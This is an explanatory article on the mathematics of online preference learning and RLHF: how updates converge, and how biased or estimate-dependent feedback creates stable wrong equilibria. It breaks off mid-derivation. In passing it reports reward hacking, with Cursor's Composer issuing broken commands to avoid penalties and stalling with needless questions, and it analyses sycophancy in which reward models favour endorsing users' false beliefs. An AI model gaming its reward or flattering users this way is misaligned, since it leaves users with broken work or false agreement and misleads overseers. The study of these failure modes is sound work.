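# When online preference learning settles on the wrong values as a stable equilibrium

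## What is online preference learning, and what does it mean for it to settle?

Online preference learning uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Someone sees two options and picks one, and a program adjusts its estimate a little before the next choice. Chess federations rate players in much the same way, using game results instead of choices. Developers of language models use larger versions of this procedure to make their models' answers more useful. The learning continues while the system is in use or in training, so the current estimate can affect which options people see later.

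After many comparisons, the estimate may settle at people's real preferences, settle at a wrong value that new feedback keeps returning it to, or never settle. Most of the math needed to tell these outcomes apart fits into a single equation with one unknown.

### Reward models and policies

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model trained on ordinary text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The language model is the policy, the rule that produces responses. This pipeline was central to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model.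 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people preferred models trained this way to much larger ones that had only been prompted.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the reward gap g, the score of A minus the score of B:

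P(A preferred to B) = σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if people choose A three times in four, the true gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of a score.

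A policy trained only to maximise the score would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy under this trade-off has an exact form:

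probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and the gap is 1.10. With β = 1, the new policy writes A 75% of the time, which is how often people choose it. With β = 0.25, the odds of A over B rise from 3 to 3⁴ = 81, and the policy writes A almost 99% of the time. A weak penalty therefore magnifies differences in the reward model's scores, including erroneous ones.

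Two popular methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the formula above to compute an implied score from the policy's own probabilities, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability that the policy's answer is preferred to another sampled answer, minus the same kind of penalty, and does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

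### Training once and training in a loop

In offline RLHF, the simplest arrangement, a developer collects the comparisons, fits the reward model, trains the policy and stops. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally defines it as the setting where the fitted model has no influence on the data. In the online version, the current policy writes the answers that people compare next, so the answers they judge in round ten depend on what the system learned in rounds one to nine.

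Preference learning methods differ in how often they collect new comparisons from an updated policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared three approaches. The offline version gathered all its comparisons from the starting policy. The periodic version stopped every 400 batches to retrain the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data so far, then gathered more with the new policy. The online version adjusted both models after every batch of 64 prompts. With an added mechanism for choosing informative pairs of answers, the online version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000.

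That is a strong practical reason to learn online, though the choices came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the scores it assigns to responses never change. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a learner can approach a fixed target, and doesn't test what happens when feedback changes or departs from the formula. Even with this simulator, earlier online algorithms that the team tried improved for a while and then got sharply worse, until the team added a small positive constant to each training signal for the policy.

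Companies have been moving the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among those trained in repeated rounds. Some companies train on feedback from customers instead of paid raters. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on signals such as emoji reactions, which they describe as sparse and occasionally adversarial. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has described retraining its Composer model on users' interactions and releasing a new version every five hours.

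The reference model can also become part of the loop. Chen, He and colleagues (*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, 2026) note that developers now periodically replace the reference with a newer model. The penalty then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, which restrains it much less than a fixed starting point would.

### Learning a single gap

Strip all this down to two fixed answers, A and B, and one unknown, the gap between them. Each comparison yields a label: 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if the person prefers B. The update is

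new gap = old gap + step size × (label − predicted probability)

where the predicted probability is σ(old gap). The rule comes from asking which small change to the gap would have made the observed choice more likely. The logarithm of the probability of the label is ln σ(g) if A won and ln(1 − σ(g)) if B won. Its derivative with respect to g is 1 − σ(g) in the first case and −σ(g) in the second, and "label − predicted probability" covers both. An expected result therefore moves the gap only slightly, and a surprising one moves it more.

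Elo ratings in chess use this rule. In the form that Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, analyse, the winner gains the step size times the probability the model had given to a loss, and the loser drops by the same amount, so the gap between them moves by twice that. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives 32 points as the multiplier. On the chess scale 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so this works out to a step size of about 0.37 for the gap. (Elo's original version used the normal curve instead of the logistic one, as *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out, but the logistic version is now all but universal.)

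Now suppose people really do prefer A three times in four, and start the gap at 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first person picks A, and the gap rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) to 0.05. The second also picks A, and it goes to 0.099. The third picks B, which pulls it back to 0.046, and the fourth picks A, which leaves it at 0.095. The path is jerky, but it has a direction, and a little algebra separates the two:

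label − σ(g) = [0.75 − σ(g)] + [label − 0.75]

The first bracket is the mean field: the average direction of the update at a given estimate. The second is noise, +0.25 three-quarters of the time and −0.75 the rest, which averages to zero. The mean field depends on where the estimate is:

| Current gap | Predicted probability of A | Mean field | Average move at step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | +0.48 | +0.048 |
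| 0 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.025 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.20 | −0.020 |

On average, updates raise the learner's value when it is below 1.10 and lower it when it is above. In this case, the learner moves towards the right answer, 1.10, from any starting point, provided the labels are honest and other conditions hold.

A real reward model has billions of parameters instead of one gap, and each comparison changes all of them. Asghari and colleagues update their reward model using the same gradient, that of the log-probability of the observed choice. Their software also limits the size of large gradients and rescales each parameter's step based on its recent gradients, so the average update no longer has exactly the same direction as the plain one. Results for the plain update therefore suggest how such systems behave but don't prove it.

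With a single pair of answers, retraining from scratch on all the accumulated data is equivalent to continuous updating with a shrinking step size. The best-fitting probability after t comparisons is the average of the labels so far, and the t-th label moves that average by 1/t times (label − old average). The same theory therefore covers periodic retraining and continuous updating, which differ mainly in their step sizes and in how often the policy changes.

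### Small steps follow a differential equation

At a gap of 0 in the example, one step moves the estimate by 0.025 on average, but the noise in that step is larger, with a standard deviation of 0.043. Over many steps the average movement outweighs the noise, because it accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

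It helps to measure time by a clock that advances by the step size at each comparison. One unit of clock time is 10 comparisons at step size 0.1, or 1,000 comparisons at step size 0.001. In either case the mean field carries the gap from 0 to about 0.22. The accumulated noise over that unit is roughly 0.43 times the square root of the step size: 0.14 for the larger step and 0.014 for the smaller. Shrink the step further and the noise all but disappears, which leaves a smooth curve, the solution of

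rate of change of the gap = mean field at the current gap

This is the ODE method, named for "ordinary differential equation". It belongs to stochastic approximation, the study of noisy incremental updates that Robbins and Monro began in 1951. The control theorist Lennart Ljung developed the method in a paper published in 1977. The report version, *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms* (Ljung, 1976), gives a heuristic argument for it. When steps are small, the estimate barely changes over a moderately long run of observations. The average update is therefore nearly constant during that run, so the updates add up to roughly the mean field times the elapsed clock time, plus noise that mostly cancels. Joined end to end, such runs approximately follow the differential equation.

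Ljung allowed the observations to depend on the algorithm's own earlier estimates because he had adaptive control in mind, where a controller's current settings affect the measurements it receives next. Online RLHF has the same structure. The mean field therefore has to account for the estimate's effect on the data. Its value at each estimate is the average update over the comparisons that the corresponding policy would generate.

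Benaïm (1999), *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, gives the general form of the correspondence. Under suitable conditions on the step sizes and the noise, the algorithm's long-run behaviour must be of a kind that the differential equation also permits, whether or not the estimates settle at a point. We can therefore study the long-run effect of millions of random comparisons by analysing the equation's deterministic flow.

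### Equilibria, basins and cycles

With one parameter, we can plot the mean field against the estimate. On average, the estimate increases where the curve is above zero and decreases where it is below. A point where the curve meets zero is an equilibrium, or fixed point, because the average update there is zero.

An equilibrium is stable if the mean field returns the estimate to it after any small push. On the graph, the curve is positive just to the left of a stable equilibrium and negative just to the right. If the curve instead goes from negative to positive, the equilibrium is unstable, and the slightest disturbance grows. An estimate can stay at an unstable equilibrium in principle, but noisy labels will normally push it away. Ljung (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the whole theory grew out of this picture. In 1970 he was simulating classifiers that learned from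 their own outputs, and found that they sometimes converged and sometimes diverged for no clear reason. He later found that convergence depended on how a certain function changed sign around the expected answer.

For the single gap with honest feedback, the curve is 0.75 − σ(g), which always falls and so crosses zero only once. Curves for other learning problems can cross zero several times. A curve that crosses zero going down at −1, up at 0.3, and down again at 1.1 has two stable equilibria, −1 and 1.1, and an unstable one at 0.3. Estimates that start below 0.3 go to −1, and those that start above it go to 1.1. These two ranges are the basins of attraction. If 1.1 is the true value, then −1 is a spurious equilibrium. A learner that starts at 0.2 goes to −1, even though labels from the same people would lead a learner that starts at 0.4 to the true value.

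Steady circulation needs at least two parameters. With only one, an estimate moving in a loop would have to pass the same point in both directions, but the mean field has only one sign at each point. (Large steps can make the estimate overshoot back and forth, but this is caused by the step size, not the mean field.) With two parameters, the mean field can circulate around a centre, spiralling outwards near it and inwards far from it. Nearby paths then approach a closed loop between these two regions and keep travelling round it. This loop is called a limit cycle. A reward model and a policy that adjust to each other provide the second dimension.

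When the step size stays fixed, as it does in Elo and in many deployed systems, "settling" means that the estimate hovers in a band around a stable equilibrium, because each new label still moves it. The band narrows as the step shrinks. Ljung's convergence results assume steps that shrink to zero, and he remarked that this is unsuitable for tracking a moving target, where the step has to stay above zero.

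### What makes an equilibrium wrong

An equilibrium is wrong if it differs from the preferences people hold independently of the system. In the running example, 75% of people prefer A, so the true gap is 1.10. Suppose a fault in the interface means that only 60% of the labels favour A. The update then settles at ln 1.5, about 0.41. More feedback of the same kind will not help, because the mean field pushes the estimate back whenever it moves towards 1.10.

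The estimate still ranks A above B, but the policy also depends on the size of the gap. With β = 0.25, the estimated gap of 0.41 leads the policy to write A about 84% of the time, while the true gap would have led it to write A 99% of the time.

This standard of correctness covers only whether the learner has found the true gap, not whether a single number treats the minority fairly. A true gap of 1.10 could describe a population in which each person chooses A three times in four, or one in which three-quarters always want A and the rest never do. The standard also assumes that preferences exist independently of the system. If months of using an assistant change what its users like, the independent target becomes hard to identify, and it is less clear what "wrong" means.

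Slow learning can look just like a wrong equilibrium if the estimate is checked only once. With honest labels and a step size of 0.001, the estimate after 1,000 comparisons is only about 0.22, a fifth of the way to the truth. But the mean field is still +0.20, so the estimate keeps rising and passes 1.0 after some 12,000 comparisons. Running more comparisons fixes slow learning but not the faulty interface. One way to tell them apart is to start two learners on opposite sides of the suspect value. If they are merely slow, both drift towards the truth, and one passes through the suspect value on the way. If the value is a stable equilibrium, both close in on it.

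Reward hacking, at least in its textbook form, is also a different problem. The reward model is frozen, and the policy finds answers that score well for bad reasons, such as length or flattery. Because the estimate of people's preferences isn't being updated, it has not settled in the dynamic sense. New comparisons that included these answers would often expose the error, because people would vote against them. At a spurious equilibrium, new comparisons are already arriving, and they sustain the error.

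In deployed systems, the two are harder to tell apart. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, versions of Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor was constantly collecting new interactions. But if the rule that converts interactions into rewards does not penalise a broken command, new data collected under that rule won't either. Unless someone changes the rule, that kind of hacking could persist as a stable equilibrium of the whole loop.

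## When do the updates converge to people's true preferences?

Statisticians have known since 1951 that the estimate of a single gap converges to the true value from any starting point if the labels are right on average and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. A reward model with many parameters also needs comparisons varied enough to determine all of them.

### The Robbins–Monro theorem

In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) studied an experimenter who can set a quantity to any level and observe a noisy response. The average response rises with the level, but the experimenter doesn't know exactly how, and wants to find the level at which the average reaches a given target. One of their applications was bioassay, where the aim might be to find the dose at which 75% of animals respond, and each test gives only a yes or a no. Their method lowers the level after a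 response above the target, raises it after a response below, and takes smaller steps over time.

To apply this to preferences, let the level be the estimated gap g, let the response be σ(g) − label, and set the target at zero. In the running example, the average response is σ(g) − 0.75. It rises with g and crosses zero at 1.10, and no single response is larger than 1 in size. Under these conditions, Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance between the estimate and the right level goes to zero, provided that the step sizes a₁, a₂, a₃, … satisfy

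a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞  and  a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + … < ∞

(They wrote the first condition differently: each step divided by the total of the steps before it must have an infinite sum. A classical result of Abel and Dini shows that the two versions are equivalent.)

The first condition lets the estimate move as far as necessary. A label and a prediction never differ by more than 1, so one comparison can't move the estimated gap by more than the step size. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 1.64, so an estimate that started at −3 could never reach −1, whatever labels people gave.

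The second condition limits the noise. In the running example, each label adds noise with a variance of 0.19 times the squared step size. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the noise has a total variance of 0.31 over an infinite run. The labels after the thousandth together contribute a standard deviation of only 0.014, so late noise can't push the estimate far from where it has settled. A constant step size fails this condition, so the estimate keeps hovering.

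Steps proportional to 1/t satisfy both conditions. So do steps proportional to 1/tᵏ for any k above 1/2 and up to 1.

### Three comparisons, step by step

Start the gap at 0, use step sizes 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and suppose the first three people answer A, B, A:

| Comparison | Step size | Label | Predicted probability of A | Change | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
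| 2 | 1/2 | B | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1/3 | A | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.34 |

The estimate is still far from 1.10, and with steps of 1/t it approaches that value very slowly. Near the truth, the mean field is about 0.19 times the remaining error, so each step removes on average only a fraction 0.19/t of that error. Over a long run the error falls roughly as 1/t^0.19, and halving it takes about 40 times as many comparisons. Ignoring noise, the estimate needs some 70,000 comparisons to pass 1.0. The theorem guarantees only that the estimate eventually converges to 1.10.

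Refitting the gap to all the labels converges far faster. If the first three labels are A, B and A, two of the three favour A, and the best-fitting gap is ln 2, or 0.69. Near the truth, each new label moves the refitted gap by about 5.3/t instead of 1/t, because the logistic curve has a slope of 0.19 there and 1/0.19 is about 5.3. After 1,000 comparisons, the typical error is 0.07.

A learner could imitate this by using steps of 5.3/t from the start, but the first A would move the gap from 0 to 2.7. Dvoretzky, in a paper for the Third Berkeley Symposium, found that the best steps in a special case of the Robbins–Monro method have the form c/(n + c′), where n counts the observations. The constant c keeps the later steps large enough, and c′ keeps the first few from being too large.

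### Rewards with many parameters

Now let the reward be a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its accuracy and its length. Write θ for the list of weights, θ* for the true weights, and z for the features of A minus the features of B. The gap is z·θ, meaning each feature difference times its weight, added up. The update becomes

new θ = old θ + step size × (label − σ(z·θ)) × z

*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup with a language model. The features come from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, and θ is a new last layer. The features stay fixed, and the learner adjusts only θ.

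The proof that θ converges to θ* has five steps.

1. *The mean field points downhill.* Define the loss at θ as the average of −ln(probability that θ gives to the choice people made). This is the logistic loss, and the average update is exactly minus its gradient.
2. *The loss has no false bottoms.* Its curvature in any direction v is the average of σ′(z·θ) × (z·v)², where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Neither factor can be negative, so the loss is convex.
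3. *The bottom is a single point, and it is the truth.* Suppose the comparisons cover every direction, so that for each v some of them have z·v different from zero. Then the curvature is positive everywhere and the loss has only one minimum. At θ* the predicted probabilities equal the real ones, the mean field is zero, and so the minimum is θ*.
4. *The squared distance to θ\* shrinks on average, apart from noise.* One update with step size a changes the expected squared distance by −2a × (average of [σ(z·θ) − σ(z·θ*)] × [z·θ − z·θ*]), plus a noise term proportional to a². The two brackets always have the same sign because σ is increasing, so the first term is progress whenever θ gets some comparison wrong.
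5. *The progress outlasts the noise.* The noise terms have a finite total because the squared steps do. If the estimate stayed away from θ*, the progress terms would add up to infinity and the squared distance would become negative, which is impossible. The estimate therefore comes arbitrarily close to θ*, and the noise still to come is too small to carry it away again.

The single-gap example illustrates the fourth step. When the estimated gap is 0, its squared distance from the true gap of 1.10 is 1.21. A step of size 1 moves the estimate to 0.5 if the person picks A and to −0.5 if the person picks B, which lowers the expected squared distance to 0.91. From an estimate of 1.0, a step of the same size would raise the expected squared distance from 0.01 to 0.19, so steps have to shrink as the estimate gets closer to the true gap.

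General convergence theorems also assume that the estimates stay in a bounded region. That follows here because the expected squared distance from the true weights cannot exceed its starting value plus the total noise. But the true weights must be finite. If everyone always chose A, the true gap would be infinite and the estimate would keep rising. Theorists usually rule this out by capping the size of the weights, and Li and colleagues move the estimate back inside the cap whenever an update takes it outside.

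Full coverage is the easiest assumption to violate without noticing. Suppose people like accurate answers and mildly dislike long ones, with true weights of 1.5 for accuracy and −0.4 for length. Suppose also that in every comparison, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. All the labels then depend on the sum of the two weights, 1.1. A learner that starts at zero raises both weights equally and ends at 0.55 each. It predicts every comparison it has seen perfectly, but its weight on length has the wrong sign. If two answers are equally accurate and one is a unit longer, it predicts that 63% of people will choose the longer one, when 40% will.

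A few comparisons between equally accurate answers would fix this in the limit, but slowly. If they make up 1% of the data, the loss still has a single minimum, at the true weights, but it is about 300 times flatter along one direction than along the other. The learner therefore finds the sum of the weights quickly but takes far longer to learn how that sum is divided between them.

### When the policy changes the comparisons

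The textbook version of the theorem assumes that comparisons come from a fixed distribution, but in online learning the distribution changes as the policy is updated. If the model is correct and the labels are honest, the distribution can change over time, and even depend on earlier estimates, as long as coverage never falls below some fixed floor. This is because the true weights predict every comparison correctly, so the mean field is zero at θ* whatever answers the policy writes, and the fourth step of the proof needs only the distribution at the current update.

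The KL penalty can supply that floor. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang analyses a learner that always optimises its current reward estimate, with a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model and no deliberate exploration. If scores lie between −B and B, this policy never makes an answer less likely than it is under the reference by more than a factor of e^(2B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.25, that factor is about 3,000, and for a pair of answers it is about nine million. So coverage never vanishes, but in the worst case it is too thin to be useful in practice. The floor also holds only while the reference stays fixed. Each time a developer replaces the reference with a newer model, an answer's probability can fall by another factor of the same size.

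### How many comparisons it takes

Convergence in the limit doesn't bound the error after a given number of comparisons, so recent papers prove finite-sample guarantees, which do. Some of these guarantees apply to the reward estimate and others to the policy's performance. A policy can perform well while the reward estimate is still wrong about answers that the policy rarely produces.

The error in the reward estimate usually falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, prove this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for a learner that ranks several language models and gives each one its own weights on the features of a prompt. The learner explores at random at first, then includes the model it currently ranks highest in every comparison. The second stage still covers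 every feature direction because, by assumption, each model is the best one for a sufficiently varied share of the prompts. The paper also bounds the average reward lost per round, which falls at about the same rate.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the square-root rate to non-linear reward models. An earlier bound for these models included an error that didn't vanish even with unlimited data. The proof requires that some setting of the parameters is exactly right, that the allowed parameter range is small enough, and that the comparisons cover every direction in which changing the parameters would change the predicted gaps.

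The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for a neural network. Each comparison can cover only one new direction, so the theorem needs at least as many comparisons as parameters. That is feasible for the 4,096 weights in the last-layer experiments by Li and colleagues, but not for a reward model with billions of trainable parameters. The theorem also concerns the best-fitting parameters, which gradient descent on a non-convex loss may not find.

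Performance guarantees usually bound the regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. If regret after T comparisons grows as √T, the average loss per comparison falls as 1/√T, but the constants in the bound can be enormous. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph by Chen and colleagues, gives a typical theorem for linear rewards. To encourage exploration, the learner favours reward models under which a high reward is attainable. Its regret bound contains the factor e^(2R + R/β), where R caps the size of the weights. With β = 0.25, the factor is about 400 for R = 1 and 160,000 for R = 2.

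The exponential comes partly from the shape of the logistic curve. A small change in the gap changes the choice probability by about 1/5 as much when the gap is 1.10, 1/150 as much when it is 5, and 1/22,000 as much when it is 10. At gaps of 5 and 10, people choose the better answer almost every time, so their labels carry very little information about how much better it is. Li and colleagues reduce the resulting penalty from the worst-case ratio to its square root, but can't remove it.

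In 2025, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* introduced the first online algorithm whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the reward range. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work and measures regret in preferences rather than rewards, because mistaking a gap of 10 for a gap of 5 is a large error in reward but a negligible one in choice probability. The monograph by Chen and colleagues describes another method, for a finite set of answers, that removes the exponential factor in the reward range but learns more slowly in the long run. Its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is T^0.67 when β = 1.

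Regret can grow much more slowly than √T if the objective includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Near the optimum, the loss under this objective is proportional to the squared error in the reward. That error falls roughly as 1/t, so total regret over T comparisons grows roughly as ln T. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a logarithmic bound without deliberate exploration in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves one for a family of penalties that includes KL, using a learner that explores.

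Kang proves an apparently stronger result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, that total regret stays below a fixed constant however long the learner runs, but this regret depends only on whether the reward model ranks the best answer first. If the model estimates a reward gap of 0.41 when the true gap is 1.10, the regret is zero by this measure. By the penalised measure, with β = 0.25, it is about 0.07 per response for as long as the error lasts. The proof also assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats all others by a minimum margin, under every reward function the learner might fit. This seems unlikely to hold literally, because a language model can usually express the same good answer in many slightly different ways.

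The experiments do not test everything the theorems prove. Li and colleagues let their method select 6,400 labels from an existing dataset. Their reward model then correctly predicted 70.4% of held-out choices, against 69.8% for refitting on all the past data at each stage, and took less than a third of the time. These results are good evidence that the method reduces computing time but little evidence that it converges to people's true preferences, because even a perfect model predicts only 75% of choices when people split 75 to 25.

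### Guarantees without an exact link

The arguments so far about recovering a gap all depend on knowing the link, the function that turns a gap into a choice probability. Some recent methods rely on weaker assumptions. The theorem by Wu and colleagues covers a general preference model, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another need not come from scores. Its guarantee is about how well the policy does as measured by that preference model, because there may be no true reward to recover.

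In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying still assume that preferences depend on a reward, but they don't assume a specific formula for turning rewards into preference probabilities. They assume only that people are more likely to prefer the option with the higher reward, that this probability rises smoothly with the gap in reward, and that swapping the options swaps the probabilities. In each round, the algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, generates batches of behaviour with the old and new versions, and asks which batch is better. After N such questions, it takes a majority vote. The policy then moves in the direction of the change if the new version wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses. This update depends on which version wins but not by how much, so the algorithm never has to convert probabilities into rewards.

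The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because the policy approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters would improve it to first order. That point could be the best policy or a mediocre one that only a large change would improve. Part of the error falls as 1/N^(1/4), where N is the number of questions per round, so halving that part takes 16 times as many questions. Another part shrinks only if people compare larger batches, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be bad at averaging over a large batch.

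The labels also don't have to be exactly right on average. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several sources of feedback to deviate from the true preferences, as long as the deviations stay within a total budget. Its upper and lower bounds on regret grow in the same way with that budget, so no algorithm can avoid the added regret. A fixed budget can cover occasional or fading errors, but a fault that distorts every label by the same amount will eventually exceed any fixed budget.

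### How each assumption can fail

- The reward model may be unable to reproduce people's choices, and the estimate then settles on a compromise that depends on which comparisons it receives.
- Labels that lean one way move the equilibrium itself, as the faulty interface moved it from 1.10 to 0.41.
- A policy that generates its own comparisons changes the loss while the learner is descending it, which is harmless only if the truth remains the minimum throughout.
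- If some kinds of answer stop appearing, nothing corrects the parameters that only those answers would test.
- Neural reward models have non-convex losses, so the estimate can end up at a minimum that isn't the truth.
- Unanimous choices have no finite gap that fits them, and the estimate can grow without limit.
- Steps that shrink too fast strand the estimate short of its target.
- Steps that shrink too slowly, or not at all, can let noise keep moving the estimate indefinitely.
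- People may change what they want, in which case there is no fixed target to converge to.

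## How can biased feedback produce a wrong equilibrium that is stable?

The harm from labelling errors depends on which answers they favour. Errors that affect two answers equally make the estimated gap between them too small, while errors that favour one answer can reverse the sign of the gap. If the errors favour whichever answer the learner currently rates higher, there can be more than one stable equilibrium, and which one the learner reaches can depend on chance.

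### Random flips shrink the gap

Suppose again that people prefer A three times in four, but that one label in five is reversed, whichever answer the person chose. Correct labels from people who chose A make up 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of all labels, and reversed labels from people who chose B add 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, so 65% of labels favor A. The mean field is then 0.65 − σ(g), which is zero only at g = ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62. The true gap is 1.10, so the estimate is too small but has the right sign.

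In general, if people prefer A with probability p and labels flip at rate f, A's share of the labels is

1/2 + (1 − 2f) × (p − 1/2)

This is on the same side of one half as p whenever f is below one half. Careless raters have the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an inattentive annotator's label as a coin toss. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so carelessness on 40% of comparisons is equivalent to a flip rate of 20%.

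A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it by replacing the predicted probability σ(g) in the update with 0.2 + 0.6σ(g), which moves the equilibrium back to 1.10.

With more than two answers, flips also make the gaps inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 1.10 and B beats C by 1.10, then A beats C by 2.20, and people choose A over C 90% of the time. The flips turn that 90% into 74%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. But they shrink the two smaller gaps to 0.62 each, which add up to 1.24. No set of scores fits all three gaps, even though the Bradley–Terry model describes people's real preferences exactly.

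### A fixed lean can reverse the ranking

Now suppose that 40% of the time raters pick B regardless of its merits, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident. A then gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the labels, and the only equilibrium is ln(0.45/0.55), about −0.20, so the learned preference favors B.

As with the faulty interface, this equilibrium is stable, and more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 leaves the refitted estimate at −0.20 but shrinks its standard error from about 0.06 to 0.006.

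The ranking reverses once the share of automatic B choices exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the rate at which the remaining labels favor A. This threshold is 9% of all labels when p is 55%, 33% when p is 75%, and 44% when p is 90%.

Taking the majority vote of several raters reduces the effect of random flips but makes a shared lean worse. With three independent raters per comparison, the majority favours A 72% of the time in the flipped example, up from 65%, and 43% of the time in the leaning example, down from 45%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, so checking whether they agree won't remove it.

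Sycophancy, where a model endorses what the user believes even when it is false, may arise this way. Suppose answer A corrects the user's mistake and answer B goes along with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward model trained on such comparisons will favour endorsement. For each pair of one endorsing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater chooses the endorsing answer. They then average these log-odds over pairs, weighting each answer by how often the starting model writes it. If the Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when the result is positive. In the two-answer example it is +0.20, so the learned reward favours B.

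Because the average is over log-odds, an answer can win most of the votes and still have a lower reward than the alternatives have on average. For example, suppose one endorsing answer is compared with ten equally likely corrections. It wins 60% of the votes against nine of them but only 1% against the tenth, which is superb. Overall it wins 54% of the votes, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the corrections have a higher average reward.

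Training the policy then magnifies the preference for B. With the same reference model as before and β = 0.25, an estimated gap of −0.20 makes the policy write B 69% of the time, instead of writing A 99% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for a bias towards endorsing users' mistakes. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each, and compared the average scores. Endorsing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the kept response was sycophantic more often on questions where endorsement had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

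This is good evidence that the lean is common and that it predicts which way optimisation pushes a model. It is weaker evidence about the lean's cause, because a reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones could favour endorsement even if its raters never did. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the mistaken belief themselves.

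Their proposed remedy lowers the scores of answers that endorse false beliefs, by just enough that the policy gives such answers no more often than the starting model did. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.20 returns the policy to writing each answer half the time. This prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but honest labels would raise the share of answers that don't endorse the false belief to 99%.

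### Labels that lean towards the current estimate

A fixed bias in the feedback produces one wrong equilibrium, which the learner would reach from any starting estimate. This need not hold if the bias depends on the learner's current estimate, as it could if raters see the system's own scores beside the answers or read an AI-written critique before choosing.

Suppose people slightly prefer A, with a true gap of 0.2, so that 55% would choose it if left alone. When they can see the system's view, the label is A with probability

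σ(0.2 + 2 tanh(g))

where g is the system's current estimate of the gap. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 when g is 0. A system with no opinion therefore leaves people's choices alone. One that strongly favours A raises A's share of the labels to 90%, and one that strongly favours B lowers it to 14%.

The mean field is now σ(0.2 + 2 tanh(g)) − σ(g). Since σ is increasing, this is zero exactly when

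g = 0.2 + 2 tanh(g)

The equation has three solutions, near −1.66, −0.21 and 2.15:

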